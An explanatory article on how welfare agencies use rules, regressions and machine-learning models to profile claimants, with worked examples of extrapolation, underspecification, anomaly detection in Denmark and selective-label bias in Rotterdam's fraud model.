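# Machine-learning profiling in public welfare: what happens in situations its designers did not foresee

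## What is a welfare profiling system, and what does it mean for one to learn from data?

Social protection means the public benefits and services that secure people against poverty, unemployment, illness, disability and old age. The agencies that run it usually have more claimants than they can examine one by one, so they have to choose whose papers to check, which households to pay and which unemployed people to see first. A profiling system helps them choose by scoring or ranking people on their recorded characteristics. The practice is older than machine learning. Chile was scoring households for aid in the early 1980s. In many newer systems, though, an algorithm rather than an official sets how much each characteristic counts, by calculating it from past cases.

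### Three uses

The most disputed use is selecting claimants for fraud or error checks. An agency has a limited number of investigators and uses the scores to decide where to send them. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls this risk profiling, which it defines as estimating how likely a person or group is to break a rule. Amnesty objects that such a system singles people out for resembling past offenders, without any concrete sign that they did something wrong. It wants governments to ban the practice in social security, including versions that run on hand-written rules.

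A second use is finding poor households. Where most people work informally, the state has no reliable record of their incomes, so it uses a proxy means test (PMT), which estimates poverty from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the building materials of the house or the number of people in it. According to *Key Elements for PMT Methods*, part of a World Bank volume on targeting social assistance, the method spread from Chile to Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico and then to many other countries with large informal economies.

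Finally, employment services sort jobseekers by their risk of staying unemployed for a long time, so that counselling and training go to people who need them rather than to those who would have found work anyway. In a 2023 survey reported in the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, 78 per cent of public employment services used some profiling tool, and roughly one in six used one based on artificial intelligence. The tools differ in what they predict, with "long-term" meaning more than twelve months in the Australian, Italian and Dutch tools and more than six in the Belgian and Swedish ones.

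Errors in a fraud check harm the people the system wrongly picks, while errors in aid and job support mostly harm those it wrongly passes over, who may never find out.

### Rules, regressions and machine learning

*Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of automation that do this work. Luis Frota, who works on social protection at the International Labour Office, separates them because each fails differently, so a claimant has to contest each in a different way.

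A legislated rule applies a formula fixed in law and doesn't predict anything. Portugal's social security portal has calculators that let people work out their entitlement in advance, using the same formula as the administration. Such a rule can be harsh or badly drafted, but somebody wrote every condition in it, and a claimant can point to the one that is wrong.

A regression formula estimates something the agency cannot observe. Most proxy means tests have roughly this form:

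estimated consumption = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a recorded fact about the household and each w is a weight. Statisticians find the weights using a survey in which interviewers measured what households consumed. In the simplest version, an algorithm picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the formula's estimates and the measured figures. The agency then applies those weights to applicants whose consumption nobody has measured. Anyone who has the weights can calculate an applicant's estimate on paper.

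Machine-learning models don't have to calculate their answer as a weighted sum. Many of those used in welfare are built from decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record, with each result determining the next test, and produces a number at the end. A random forest averages many trees grown on different samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can easily follow a single tree, but the fraud model that Rotterdam used until 2021 summed 500, which is too many for anyone to follow. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports found the number of trees when it obtained the model file.

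The line between the regression and the machine-learning model is blurry, since an algorithm fits both to data. *PMT, Machine Learning, and Big Data*, from the same World Bank volume, distinguishes them by the modeller's goal. In traditional regression the goal is a correctly specified model, whereas in machine learning it is accuracy on cases the model has not seen. A modeller using machine learning therefore accepts some systematic error (bias) if that makes the model less sensitive to which cases happened to be in the training data (variance).

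Readability does not settle the matter either. Colombia kept the income parameters of its Sisbén poverty score confidential, so the households it ranked could not read the formula, though it was readable in principle. Amsterdam built a fraud-screening model with an "explainable boosting machine", a machine-learning method designed to show people what each input contributes; Lighthouse Reports counted 15 inputs. Frota writes that the inference parameters of machine-learning systems cannot be observed. That is too strong, because journalists have obtained such a model and rerun it, but they could not read a reason from it as one reads a clause in a statute.

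How a system behaves in situations its designers did not foresee depends more on who set its weights than on who can read them. A hand-specified rule is a condition or points table whose terms and weights people chose. A learned model is a scoring function whose weights or branches an algorithm fitted to past cases. By that definition, a regression-based proxy means test is a learned model, even if it looks like a points table. Programmes do switch between the two. Kenya's cash transfer for orphans and vulnerable children began with 17 yes-or-no questions and classed a household as poor if it had eight or more yeses. Evaluations then showed that the test was bad at identifying poor households, and the programme replaced it with a fitted formula.

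### How a model is made

*From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2024) shows the steps well because the researchers built learned models alongside the hand-specified one that Catalonia's regional employment service was already using. The service's model is a points table that scores each jobseeker's employability from 0 to 139, using weights that the researchers say came from "human intuition".

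They started from 292,725 past spells of unemployment that began between 2017 and 2022, each described by facts such as age, last occupation and earlier spells out of work. Each spell also needed a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. Here the label was whether the spell lasted at least 365 days, which can be worked out from dates. Fraud labels are less reliable because they record what an earlier investigation concluded, and they may group honest mistakes with deceit, as Rotterdam's did.

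In the next step, called fitting, the algorithm adjusts weights or branches until the model's output matches the labels as closely as it can. A flexible model can match them too closely by picking up quirks of its particular cases, so modellers hold some cases back. Junquera and Kern fitted their models on 80 per cent of the spells from 2017 to 2020, used the other 20 per cent to choose a threshold, and kept the spells from 2022 for the final test.

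The fitted model turns any new record into a score, in this case an estimated probability of long-term unemployment. To compare it with the points table, the researchers measured how often each ranked a randomly drawn long spell as riskier than a randomly drawn shorter one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent; the points table scored 59.3 per cent and the random forest 73.5. Learned models have also done better in Australia, where Sansone and Zhu's predictions of the share of the next four years people would spend on income support were at least 22 per cent more accurate than those of standard early-warning systems, according to IZA's *Machine learning in the welfare system* (2021). The Catalan comparison somewhat favours the forest, because the points table ignores a person's earlier unemployment, which the fitted models use. Some of the gain may therefore come from better records rather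 than from learning as such. But a plain logistic regression on the same records reached only 64.6 per cent, which suggests that the forest's flexibility also helped.

A score does nothing until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the agency acts. Junquera and Kern tried two. One balanced the share of long spells caught against the share of shorter spells correctly left alone. The other assumed a fixed budget and flagged only scores as high as the top tenth in the earlier data. The random forest and its scores stayed the same, yet the results on the 2022 spells look like those of two different systems:

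| Threshold | Long spells caught | Flagged spells that turned out long | All spells classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 79.3% | 26.3% | 59.5% |
| Fixed budget | 32.3% | 48.1% | 83.0% |

Those percentages imply that the balanced threshold flags about half of all spells and the budget threshold about one in nine. The last column can mislead. Only 16.6 per cent of the 2022 spells became long, so a rule that predicted a short spell for everybody would have been right 83.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the random forest at the budget threshold.

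In practice, an office's capacity often determines the risk threshold above which people get help. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which uses German jobseekers as a case study, treats profiling as ranking people for a limited number of places. The threshold then reflects how much help the office can provide, not a judgment about how much risk is too much.

A person usually reviews or acts on the result after the system applies its threshold. Catalan caseworkers changed the group assigned by the rule-based system in 20 per cent of cases. The Flemish employment service sorts jobseekers into four colour bands by their estimated chance of finding work within six months, and counsellors give priority to the red band, where that chance is below 35 per cent. The OECD also describes a fifth band, black, for people whose records are too incomplete to score, and counsellors give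 them the same priority. This arrangement sensibly deals with missing data, but a person with a complete but very unusual record is still scored and placed in one of the other four bands.

### Frozen, retrained and self-updating models

All the learning described so far happens before the model scores its first real claimant. What happens afterwards varies, and the term "self-learning" does not distinguish between the different cases.

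An agency can fit a model once and then use it for years without updating it. The Dutch employment service developed its Work Profiler between 2007 and 2010, reducing 550 candidate questions and facts to 20, and introduced it nationwide in 2015. The OECD mentions a single, recent revision. If the weights did not change before that revision, a jobseeker who registered in 2020 received a score based on how people had found work a decade or more earlier.

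An agency can also refit the model on newer cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department refits the model whenever performance drops significantly or a fairness check finds statistical disparities. Between refits, a model of this kind is as fixed as the Work Profiler.

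A model can also adjust its own weights as each new outcome arrives, without anyone releasing a new version. Many people picture this when they hear "machine learning", and Amnesty International includes it in its glossary, describing a deployed system that can "ingest new data and change itself over time". According to their published descriptions, neither the Dutch nor the British tool works this way.

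The confusion has reached the courts. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a system that linked up to 17 government databases to produce fraud-risk reports. The case summary in ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* records a finding that SyRI had the potential to be a "deep learning" system because the agencies could adjust its risk models. Engineers use that term for neural networks with many layers. Adjustments by officials do not make a model deep learning or self-updating. The court's underlying worry, that outsiders could not verify how the system worked, applies under any of these descriptions.

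Much of the argument about unforeseen situations depends on whether people have in mind a model that is frozen, retrained or self-updating. A frozen model always gives the same record the same score, so an auditor who tested it in March has also tested the version in use in October, but it keeps making the same errors. Retraining can correct them, but this produces a new model that needs testing again, often trained on labels that exist only because the old model flagged those cases for investigation. If a model updates itself, the version that scored a claimant may no longer exist when the claimant appeals.

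Any of these systems would also adapt more slowly than people tend to think. A model can learn about a new situation only from cases whose outcome is known, and if the outcome is twelve months of unemployment, the first such case is a year away.

### Hit rates and base rates

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are committing fraud, a base rate of 2 per cent. A model flags the 1,000 claimants with the highest scores, and investigators find fraud in 80 of them.

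The hit rate, meaning the share of selected cases in which investigators find what they were looking for, is 80 out of 1,000, or 8 per cent. Drawing 1,000 names at random would have turned up about 20 frauds, or 2 per cent. The agency can truthfully say that its model is four times better than chance, and a critic can truthfully say that it accuses the wrong person 92 times in 100, since 920 of the 1,000 people under investigation did nothing wrong. The model also misses 120 of the 200 frauds.

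Even a perfect model would have a hit rate of only 20 per cent if it flagged 1,000 people, because only 200 of the claimants are committing fraud. Raising the threshold would flag fewer people, which would normally improve the hit rate but also miss more fraud. Under the current model, an honest claimant has a 9.4 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged (920 of 9,800).

### What a flag leads to

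The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what follows it. In Amsterdam's design, a flagged application was not automatically rejected, but Lighthouse Reports notes that investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit the home. In Rotterdam, some flags led only to a document check, while others led to home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors found this way could lead to a benefit cut, a large repayment demand or loss of the benefit.

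Waiting is also a burden on claimants. The BBC reported in *Universal Credit* that British requests for advances go to civil servants if they are scored as risky, and payment is on hold until staff have dealt with the referral. DWP puts the median extra delay at one day for requests that staff go on to approve. That is short, but the advances are for people who need money before their first regular payment.

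In a proxy means test, the score determines eligibility, and there may be no investigation. A household that the formula places just above the cut-off gets nothing.

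## What does a learned model do with a case unlike any it was trained on?

A learned model produces a score for any complete record an agency enters. It calculates the score the same way whether the training data included ten thousand similar people or none, so the score for someone unlike anyone in that data depends heavily on the type of formula the model uses.

### Eight moves in a year

Suppose a woman has left a violent husband and moved between refuges eight times in a year because he keeps finding her. She claims help with her housing costs. The agency checks some claimants for overpayments, and it considers changes of address when choosing whom to check, since people who move sometimes keep drawing benefit for a home they have left. Nobody in its past cases moved more than three times in a year.

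The agency could use a hand-specified rule. Its points table gives one point for each move, up to three, and more points for other things such as undeclared wages. The agency would check anyone with four or more points. The woman has nothing else against her, so she has three points.

It could instead fit a logistic model, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to its past cases. Suppose the algorithm arrives at this formula:

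log-odds of an overpayment = −3 + 0.7 × moves

The odds are the probability of an overpayment divided by the probability of none, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds back into a probability. In practice, each further move roughly doubles the odds.

The agency could instead fit a decision tree that sorts claimants into groups with no moves, one move, two moves, and three or more moves. The tree uses the share of past cases in each group that involved overpayments as the probability for every claimant in that group. With either learned model, the agency checks people whose probability of overpayment is above 50 per cent.

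| Moves in the year | Points table | Logistic model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 point | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 points | 17% | 16% |
| 3 | 3 points | 29% | 25% |
| 8 | 3 points | 93% | 25% |

For people with three moves or fewer, the choice of method makes little difference. The two learned models' estimates differ by at most about four percentage points, and no method selects anyone solely because of their moves. For the woman's record, the estimates differ by 68 percentage points. The logistic model selects her for a check, but the tree and the points table do not.

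The 93 per cent comes from odds that roughly double with each move. They are about 0.4 to 1 at three moves, and five more doublings multiply them by about 33, to 13.5 to 1. The tree's estimate stops rising at three moves because its last test is whether a claimant moved three times or more. No past case went beyond three, so the tree could not learn a further test, and it gives the woman the rate for people who moved exactly three times.

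Random forests and boosted models consist of trees, so their scores also level off outside the range of the training data. Like the logistic model, a proxy means test built as a weighted sum gives each extra room or child the same weight, however large the house or family.

When a model scores a case outside the range of its training data, statisticians call this extrapolation. Nobody knows which of the three answers is right. Perhaps eight moves bring eight chances for a payment to go to the wrong address, or perhaps refuge staff report every move on the day it happens and her file is the most accurate in the city. The past cases hold no evidence either way, and the 93 per cent comes from extending a straight line.

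### Who chose the answer

The person who wrote the cap of three into the points table was probably not thinking of refuges, but did decide that moves beyond the third should not count, and a claimant's adviser can ask why. Nobody decided that the woman should score 93 per cent. An analyst chose a model that is a straight line in log-odds, probably because it is the usual choice, an algorithm found the 0.7, and together these produced her score. In the tree, the last group begins at three because the data ran out there.

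Analysts can make some of this choice themselves, but only if they think about large counts in advance. For example, if they cap the count at three before fitting, the logistic model gives the woman 29 per cent.

The methods also differ in how easily an outsider can find out in advance what they do with an unusual case. Anyone who reads the points table can see that eight moves earn three points. The two learned models here are nearly as easy to work out because they have only one input. For a model with dozens of inputs and hundreds of trees, the practical way to find out what it does with a record is to make up the record and run it. This requires access to the model and someone who has already thought of the case, such as a woman with eight moves, whereas a reader of the points table might notice the cap while looking for something else.

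None of the methods shows that her case is unfamiliar. Rules can at least leave a visible gap. If the table listed points for zero, one, two and three moves and then stopped, a clerk with her file would find no row for it and would have to ask someone. A fitted formula leaves no such gap because it produces a score for any number of moves. Engineers can add a check that withholds the score when a record is unfamiliar, but they have to build it separately.

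### Many models fit the same past

The logistic model's straight line was one choice among many. Here is a curve that fits the same past cases about as well:

log-odds of an overpayment = −3 + moves − 0.1 × moves²

For zero to three moves the curve gives 5, 11, 20 and 29 per cent, all within about three points of the straight line. If the agency has a few hundred past cases for each number of moves, chance alone could produce gaps of that size, so the agency cannot tell from the data which formula is better. For eight moves the curve gives 20 per cent, the same as for two. Whether an investigator contacts the woman now depends on a choice of formula that made almost no difference to anyone in the training data.

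Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data resembling the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The team trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. In one experiment, models for detecting diabetic eye disease performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, but their performance varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Because the models' scores on the ordinary test are so close, those scores can't be used to choose the model that will work best in unfamiliar cases.

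Most of those experiments used large neural networks, which are far more flexible than a benefit agency's regression, so they cannot show how serious the problem is in welfare. But simple models can have the same problem. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), studied linear models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. On one dataset, a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equal models the researchers picked. These people were in the data used to fit the models, so the disagreement can extend well beyond unusual cases.

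A. Feder Cooper and colleagues later measured the same instability in another way. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), they refitted models on resampled versions of the same data and found that decisions about some people varied so much as to be effectively arbitrary. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that if many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them on other grounds without losing accuracy. An agency could, for instance, prefer the curve to the straight line because it does less damage to people in refuges, but it would first have to compare the two on such people.

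### A high score is not a sign of familiarity

In a logistic model, a score of 93 per cent may reflect little more than how far a case lies from the past cases. Twelve moves would give 99.5 per cent, and an extreme value with a negative weight would push the score towards zero. Some of the most extreme scores therefore belong to the people about whom the past cases hold the least information. The score estimates the chance of an overpayment, assuming the formula is right, but doesn't show how many similar past cases the estimate rests on.

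Statisticians usually express doubt about a fitted weight by giving a range. Suppose the increase per move could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, with the score at three moves unchanged. The woman's probability would then lie between 83 and 97 per cent. This narrow range depends on the score following a straight line, and the 20 per cent from the curve is far below it.

The tree's 25 per cent is misleading in the opposite way, because it looks ordinary. The tree gives the same score to a person who really did move three times and whose case resembles hundreds of earlier ones. Someone scanning a list for odd scores would miss it.

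### Ordinary facts in new combinations

A record of eight moves is easy to flag as unfamiliar by comparing it with the highest count in the training data. Most unfamiliar claimants are harder to spot. For example, a 29-year-old widow who is self-employed and cares for a disabled brother has an unusual combination of circumstances, but no single value on her record is extreme.

Claimants with rare combinations of circumstances are common. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no facts, each true of 5 per cent of claimants and independent of the others. Any particular four of them will be true of about one claimant in 160,000, so a training set of 100,000 cases will contain, on average, fewer than one person with that combination. Yet about 6 per cent of claimants will have at least four of these facts on their record, because there are more than 27,000 possible sets of four. Real facts are not independent,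 which makes some combinations much more common than this and others rarer still, but a large number of people can still each be unusual in a different way.

A logistic model scores a new combination of facts by adding up their separate contributions, unless the modeller has included special terms for particular pairs. Suppose the woman's record shows a recent move, a new bank account and a husband registered at another address, and each adds 1 to log-odds that start at −3. One alone gives a probability of 12 per cent, and all three give 50 per cent. If the three hardly ever occurred together in past cases, the data provide little evidence on whether they add up like this. In her case all three result from fleeing her husband, so the formula counts the same event three times.

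A decision tree classifies her using only the facts its tests cover. If it splits on moves and then on age, it groups her with other people her age who have moved, and does not use the bank account or the husband's address.

More training data would help only with differences that the record contains. If no field distinguishes a refuge from any other address, a model trained on a thousand refuge residents would still treat them like other people who move often.

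### When being unusual is itself suspicious

Unlike these methods, anomaly detection measures how unfamiliar a case is. It ranks records by how much they differ from the rest and needs no labels, so an agency can use it without a single proven case of fraud. It flags claimants who resemble too few other claimants, rather than those who resemble past offenders.

The isolation forest is a widely used method for finding unusual records. It takes a random sample of records, picks an input at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random point between that input's lowest and highest values. It cuts each piece the same way until every record is alone or it reaches a set limit, then repeats the process on many other samples. Unusual records tend to be alone after a few cuts, so the fewer cuts a record needs on average, the higher its anomaly score.

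Suppose the sample includes the woman in the refuge, who has moved eight times. If the algorithm picks the number of moves, it cuts at a random point between zero and eight. Everybody else has moved three times or fewer, so the cut has a five-in-eight chance of separating her from them at once. This is the only method so far that measures how unfamiliar her case is, and an agency that used it to choose whom to investigate would move her towards the top of the list for that reason.

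### Denmark's search for unusual households

Denmark profiles benefit claimants on a national scale. Its benefit authority, Udbetaling Danmark, paid about 241 billion kroner to some 2.4 million people in 2021, including pensioners and parents. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), a data unit merges public registers of family ties, addresses, buildings, income and tax, then uses models to list claimants for further checks. The authority reportedly used about 60 models in 2019, and Amnesty obtained redacted documents on four of them.

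"Really Single" is an isolation forest that looks for outliers among people who claim the extra money paid to single parents and single pensioners. Its inputs include income, past cohabitation, length of residence in the area, and the size of the home and its number of rooms. The documents explain that income helps to find people who earn so little that they are unlikely to manage alone. Such a low income may point to a hidden partner, but the person may also simply be poor.

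A second model applies a clustering method to sick-leave claims. The method groups similar records and can leave those with too few near neighbours outside any group. The other two models learn from past cases. "Fictitious Employment" is meant to detect people who invented a job to claim maternity pay, and the authority trained it on roughly 30 known frauds. Amnesty International elsewhere gives the number as 25, all from 2016. With so few examples, almost any new claimant is unlike most of them. The model also uses naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of one another within each class. These inputs include a family-owned employer, the length of the contract and a pay rise before the leave. A woman who has just taken a genuine job in her brother's firm might match all three for one innocent reason.

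Amnesty's main objection is that "unusual" means unlike the majority. It cites a 2022 study of older people in Denmark, which found that 3 per cent of the majority population lived in extended families, compared with 14 per cent of those of Arab background, 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation by Amnesty's own researchers, also mentions people with more than two children. Officials told Amnesty they would be suspicious if 20 adults were registered in a two-room flat. Few people would object to a question about that flat, but a grandmother who shares a small home with her son's family may differ from the average in the same direction.

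The legal category is hard to define. The authority's guidelines state that there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting, and that two people can count as cohabiting without being a couple. One pensioner, married for 46 years, told Amnesty that his municipality had questioned his marital status because his wife lived in a nursing home. Amnesty does not show that a model selected him, but his case shows that an unusual household can be hard to classify even for a person who has all the facts, so an outlier score cannot be expected to classify one.

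The fourth model, "Model Abroad", is used to find people who have left Denmark without telling the authority. It scores how strong a claimant's ties to other countries are compared with those of other claimants, using citizenship as one of its inputs. According to the documents, the authority concentrates on people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), then selects those with the most unusual living conditions. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination.

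The authority disputes that. It replied that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, and that a claimant is selected for follow-up only if they have weak or no ties to Denmark and at least medium ties elsewhere. It added that citizenship carries little weight and can never produce more than a weak tie on its own. It also rejected, without giving reasons, the finding that its models have discriminatory structures built into them. Its description of how ties are weighed answers the charge that a foreign passport is enough to put someone on the list, but doesn't address people whose Danish ties look weak because the registers hold little about them, such as recent arrivals.

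Nobody outside the authority can say how large the effect on minorities is, and perhaps nobody inside it can either. GIJN reports that the authority turned down a joint audit and withheld its code and data, saying that the data were sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models. It told Amnesty that it had no demographic data on the people it scored and that it continually overwrote its information on high-risk cases. Amnesty has good evidence about the design, from the authority's own documents and staff, but its argument that the results are unequal, though plausible, has no measurements to support it.

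The authority did give Amnesty these figures for 2023:

| Check | Cases passed to investigators | Investigations opened | Benefit stopped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single status ("Really Single") | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Unreported departure ("Model Abroad") | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Parental leave (including "Fictitious Employment") | 491 | 207 | 72 |

Amnesty divides the last column by the first to get success rates of 33, 7 and 15 per cent, and concludes that 54 per cent of the investigations into single status produced no result. These percentages are only rough because, as the authority had warned, an investigation opened in one year may end in another, so the columns do not follow the same group of people. Even so, the anomaly detector has the best ratio, and an odd household may well be a useful clue to a wrong single-person payment. But without results from a random control sample,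 there is no way to tell how much better than chance the detector is.

Annika Jacobsen, who headed the data unit, defended its work in Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023). She said that a flag is not a finding of guilt and that a person always reviews the case. She considers anonymous tips unreliable, and random checks unfair because they burden people whom the authority has no grounds to suspect. Her argument against random checks is partly persuasive when a model has found signs of an actual overpayment. But anomaly detection flags people for being unusual, and her argument assumes, without showing, that this is a ground for suspicion. Random checks would also spread the burden across all claimants, while anomaly detection can flag the same people repeatedly. A large family in a small flat, for example, will still be an outlier the year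 after an investigator clears it, unless the authority takes the result into account.

Local investigators have mixed views of the data unit. Pulitzer Center reports that municipal officials gave it an average satisfaction score of between 4 and 5 out of 7 in 2022. The head of Copenhagen's control team, Morten Bruun Jonassen, said that very few of the cases he saw involved fraud, and that he had not noticed the unit's leads getting better. The unit selected nearly 50,000 cases in 2022, a much wider group than those in the table, and 8 per cent ended in some kind of penalty. It recovered 23.1 million euros on an annual budget of 3.1 million, so the searches can pay for themselves even when the great majority of the people selected have done nothing punishable.

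Germany has begun to look for anomalies too. Since 1 July 2026 its Federal Employment Agency has been allowed to search across local jobcentres for patterns that suggest organized benefit fraud, according to Gegen-Hartz's *Grundsicherung*, an article on a website that campaigns for claimants. The agency cannot cut anyone's benefit because of a match, but it must inform the responsible office, which then examines the case. The site is concerned that a connection with other people's cases can now trigger questions even if a claimant has reported everything correctly. Several women registered at one refuge would be connected in this way.

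### When a model can sensibly fill the gap

The points table helped the woman because she was facing a fraud check, where points count against a person, but it is not the better choice in general. Suppose instead that an aid programme gives one point for each dependent child, again up to three. A grandmother raising seven grandchildren gets the same three points as a couple with three children, and the programme may turn her away. A regression fitted to household survey data would keep adding to her estimated need with each child, even if no family in the survey had more than five. The amount added per child would probably be too large or too small, since large families save on some things and not on others, but the estimate would correctly rise with family size. A decision tree would repeat the cap's mistake by giving her the same estimate as everyone else in its group of largest families.

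The straight line works better for the grandmother because the reason behind the pattern still holds outside the range of the data. A sixth child needs food just as a fifth does. In the invented agency's files, moves were associated with overpayments because people forgot to report their new address. If refuge staff report the moves, that reason no longer applies, and the extra moves are little evidence of overpayment.

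A learned model often copes better when the facts of a case are ordinary and only their combination is new. A jobseeker may be the only former glassblower in the region, but the model can still use what it learned from other people of his age with similar gaps in their work history. A points table with no entry for his trade will typically give him zero for it, even though nobody considered what the trade should score. In the Catalan comparison, the random forest ranked jobseekers from a later year considerably better than the employment service's points table did. Many of those jobseekers presumably had combinations of facts that no earlier record contained. However, the result is an average over everyone, and a model can improve the average while doing badly on the few people who are least like those in its training data.

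A learned model should therefore do well on a new case when the case lies among familiar ones, the record contains the facts that make it different, and those facts affect the outcome as they did before. An analyst can check the first condition by measuring how far the new case is from past cases, but checking the other two requires knowledge of how people live and how offices work. For example, an analyst who asks a refuge worker how changes of address get reported might then cap the count of moves or add a field for refuges, neither of which the past cases would have suggested.

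## What does a model learn when its examples come from past investigations?

In fraud detection, even claimants in common circumstances can get misleading scores, because an agency knows the outcome only for the people it chose to investigate. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. A model trained on them learns partly who makes errors and partly whom investigators used to visit, and analysts often can't tell the two apart from the files.

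### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 people in its northern districts and 10,000 in its southern ones, and 5 per cent of each group receive the wrong amount. For years the city has investigated 20 per cent of northerners and 2 per cent of southerners, chosen at random within each group, and its investigators find every error in the cases they examine.

| | North | South |
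|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual errors | 500 | 500 |
| People investigated | 2,000 | 200 |
| Errors found | 100 | 10 |
| Error rate if everyone else counts as clean | 1% | 0.1% |
| Error rate among people investigated | 5% | 5% |

If an analyst labels everyone without a recorded error as clean, the north looks ten times as risky as the south, at 1 per cent against 0.1 per cent. The whole difference comes from where the city sent its investigators. A larger dataset of the same kind would show the same gap with less statistical uncertainty. Deleting the district field might not help either, since rent, language or type of housing can reveal where somebody lives.

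The analyst could instead train the model only on the 2,200 people whom the city investigated. Both groups then show the correct error rate of 5 per cent, though the southern figure is uncertain because it is based on only 200 people. Chance could easily have produced between four and 16 errors among them, a rate of 2 to 8 per cent.

This repair works because the city drew names at random within each group. Suppose it had investigated southerners only after tips from neighbours, and 80 of the 200 tips were right. The error rate among investigated southerners would then be 40 per cent, and a model trained on these cases would score the south as eight times riskier than the north. The neighbours had seen something not recorded in the files, perhaps a partner who had moved in. The algorithm can only link the extra errors to facts in the files, such as the district. Training on investigated people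 is much safer if investigators chose them using only facts that the model also uses, but tips and hunches usually draw on other facts.

### What the label calls fraud

Even when a label such as Rotterdam's correctly records an error, it does not show whether the person meant to deceive anyone. DataEthics.eu's *Algorithmic Models for Detecting Welfare Fraud Are Risky* points out that people with weaker language skills may make more mistakes in their paperwork. A model trained on such a label puts people who make these mistakes in the same class as people who set out to cheat.

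Suppose 90 of the 100 errors found in the north were forms filled in wrongly and ten were hidden wages. An algorithm will match those labels best by picking out people who struggle with forms. That may work well if the city wants to find any wrong payment, though a phone call would then make more sense than an investigation. But if the city wants to find hidden wages, the model will mostly send investigators to the wrong people, and the form errors they find will still be recorded as successes.

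Estimates of how much fraud exists vary widely too. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), consulting firms, which often sell the models, have put welfare fraud at close to 5 per cent of benefit spending, while some national audit offices estimate between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent. Part of the gap may come from whether the estimates include honest mistakes.

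### Rotterdam's training data

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model trained on such labels to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and in an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file, the source code and, by accident, the training data. The city had refused to release the data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but the code behind the charts contained the data.

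The model is a gradient boosting machine whose trees each apply up to nine yes-or-no tests. It uses 315 inputs, around 20 of them about language. Others record caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. Some seem to have little to do with benefits, such as whether the person plays sport or how often they have emailed the city.

Rotterdam trained the model only on people it had already investigated, so it avoided the mistake of treating everyone else as compliant. But the city had selected some of those people at random, some because of anonymous tips, and others through themed studies, which might cover, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It retrained the model every year with new data that included people the model had selected.

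About half of the people in the training data had a recorded breach of the rules, compared with 21 per cent in the city's random checks. If the city had over-sampled rule-breakers to the same degree in every group, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would not change. Mixing selection methods, however, can distort the ranking. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of tips that uncover more breaches than themed studies do. If women came to the city's attention mostly through tips, the model would score them higher even if they broke the rules no more often than men. Nobody has shown that this happened in Rotterdam, but the way the city assembled its data makes some distortion of this kind likely.

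The training data also included only 52 people under 27 out of roughly 12,700. About 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients were under 27, so a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Yet age influenced the score far more than any other input, and being young raised it. If many of the 52 came from tips or from a single themed study, the data contained almost no evidence about ordinary 23-year-olds on welfare.

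### Changing one trait at a time

To find out how the model used gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, and left the rest of each record unchanged. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. Any difference had to come from the gender field.

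Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the threshold. When the journalists changed all the fields on Dutch skills together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score above it as people with good Dutch. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 for the oldest to 0.56 for the youngest.

In the unaltered data, parents were over-represented in the riskiest tenth by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship. People with money problems were also over-represented by a factor of 1.7, but that figure comes from the unaltered data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the money problems themselves.

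The effects of these traits add up. The journalists combined several of them in a hypothetical migrant mother, who was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. They also found that people with the language code 0, which the city could not explain, were over-represented among the high scores.

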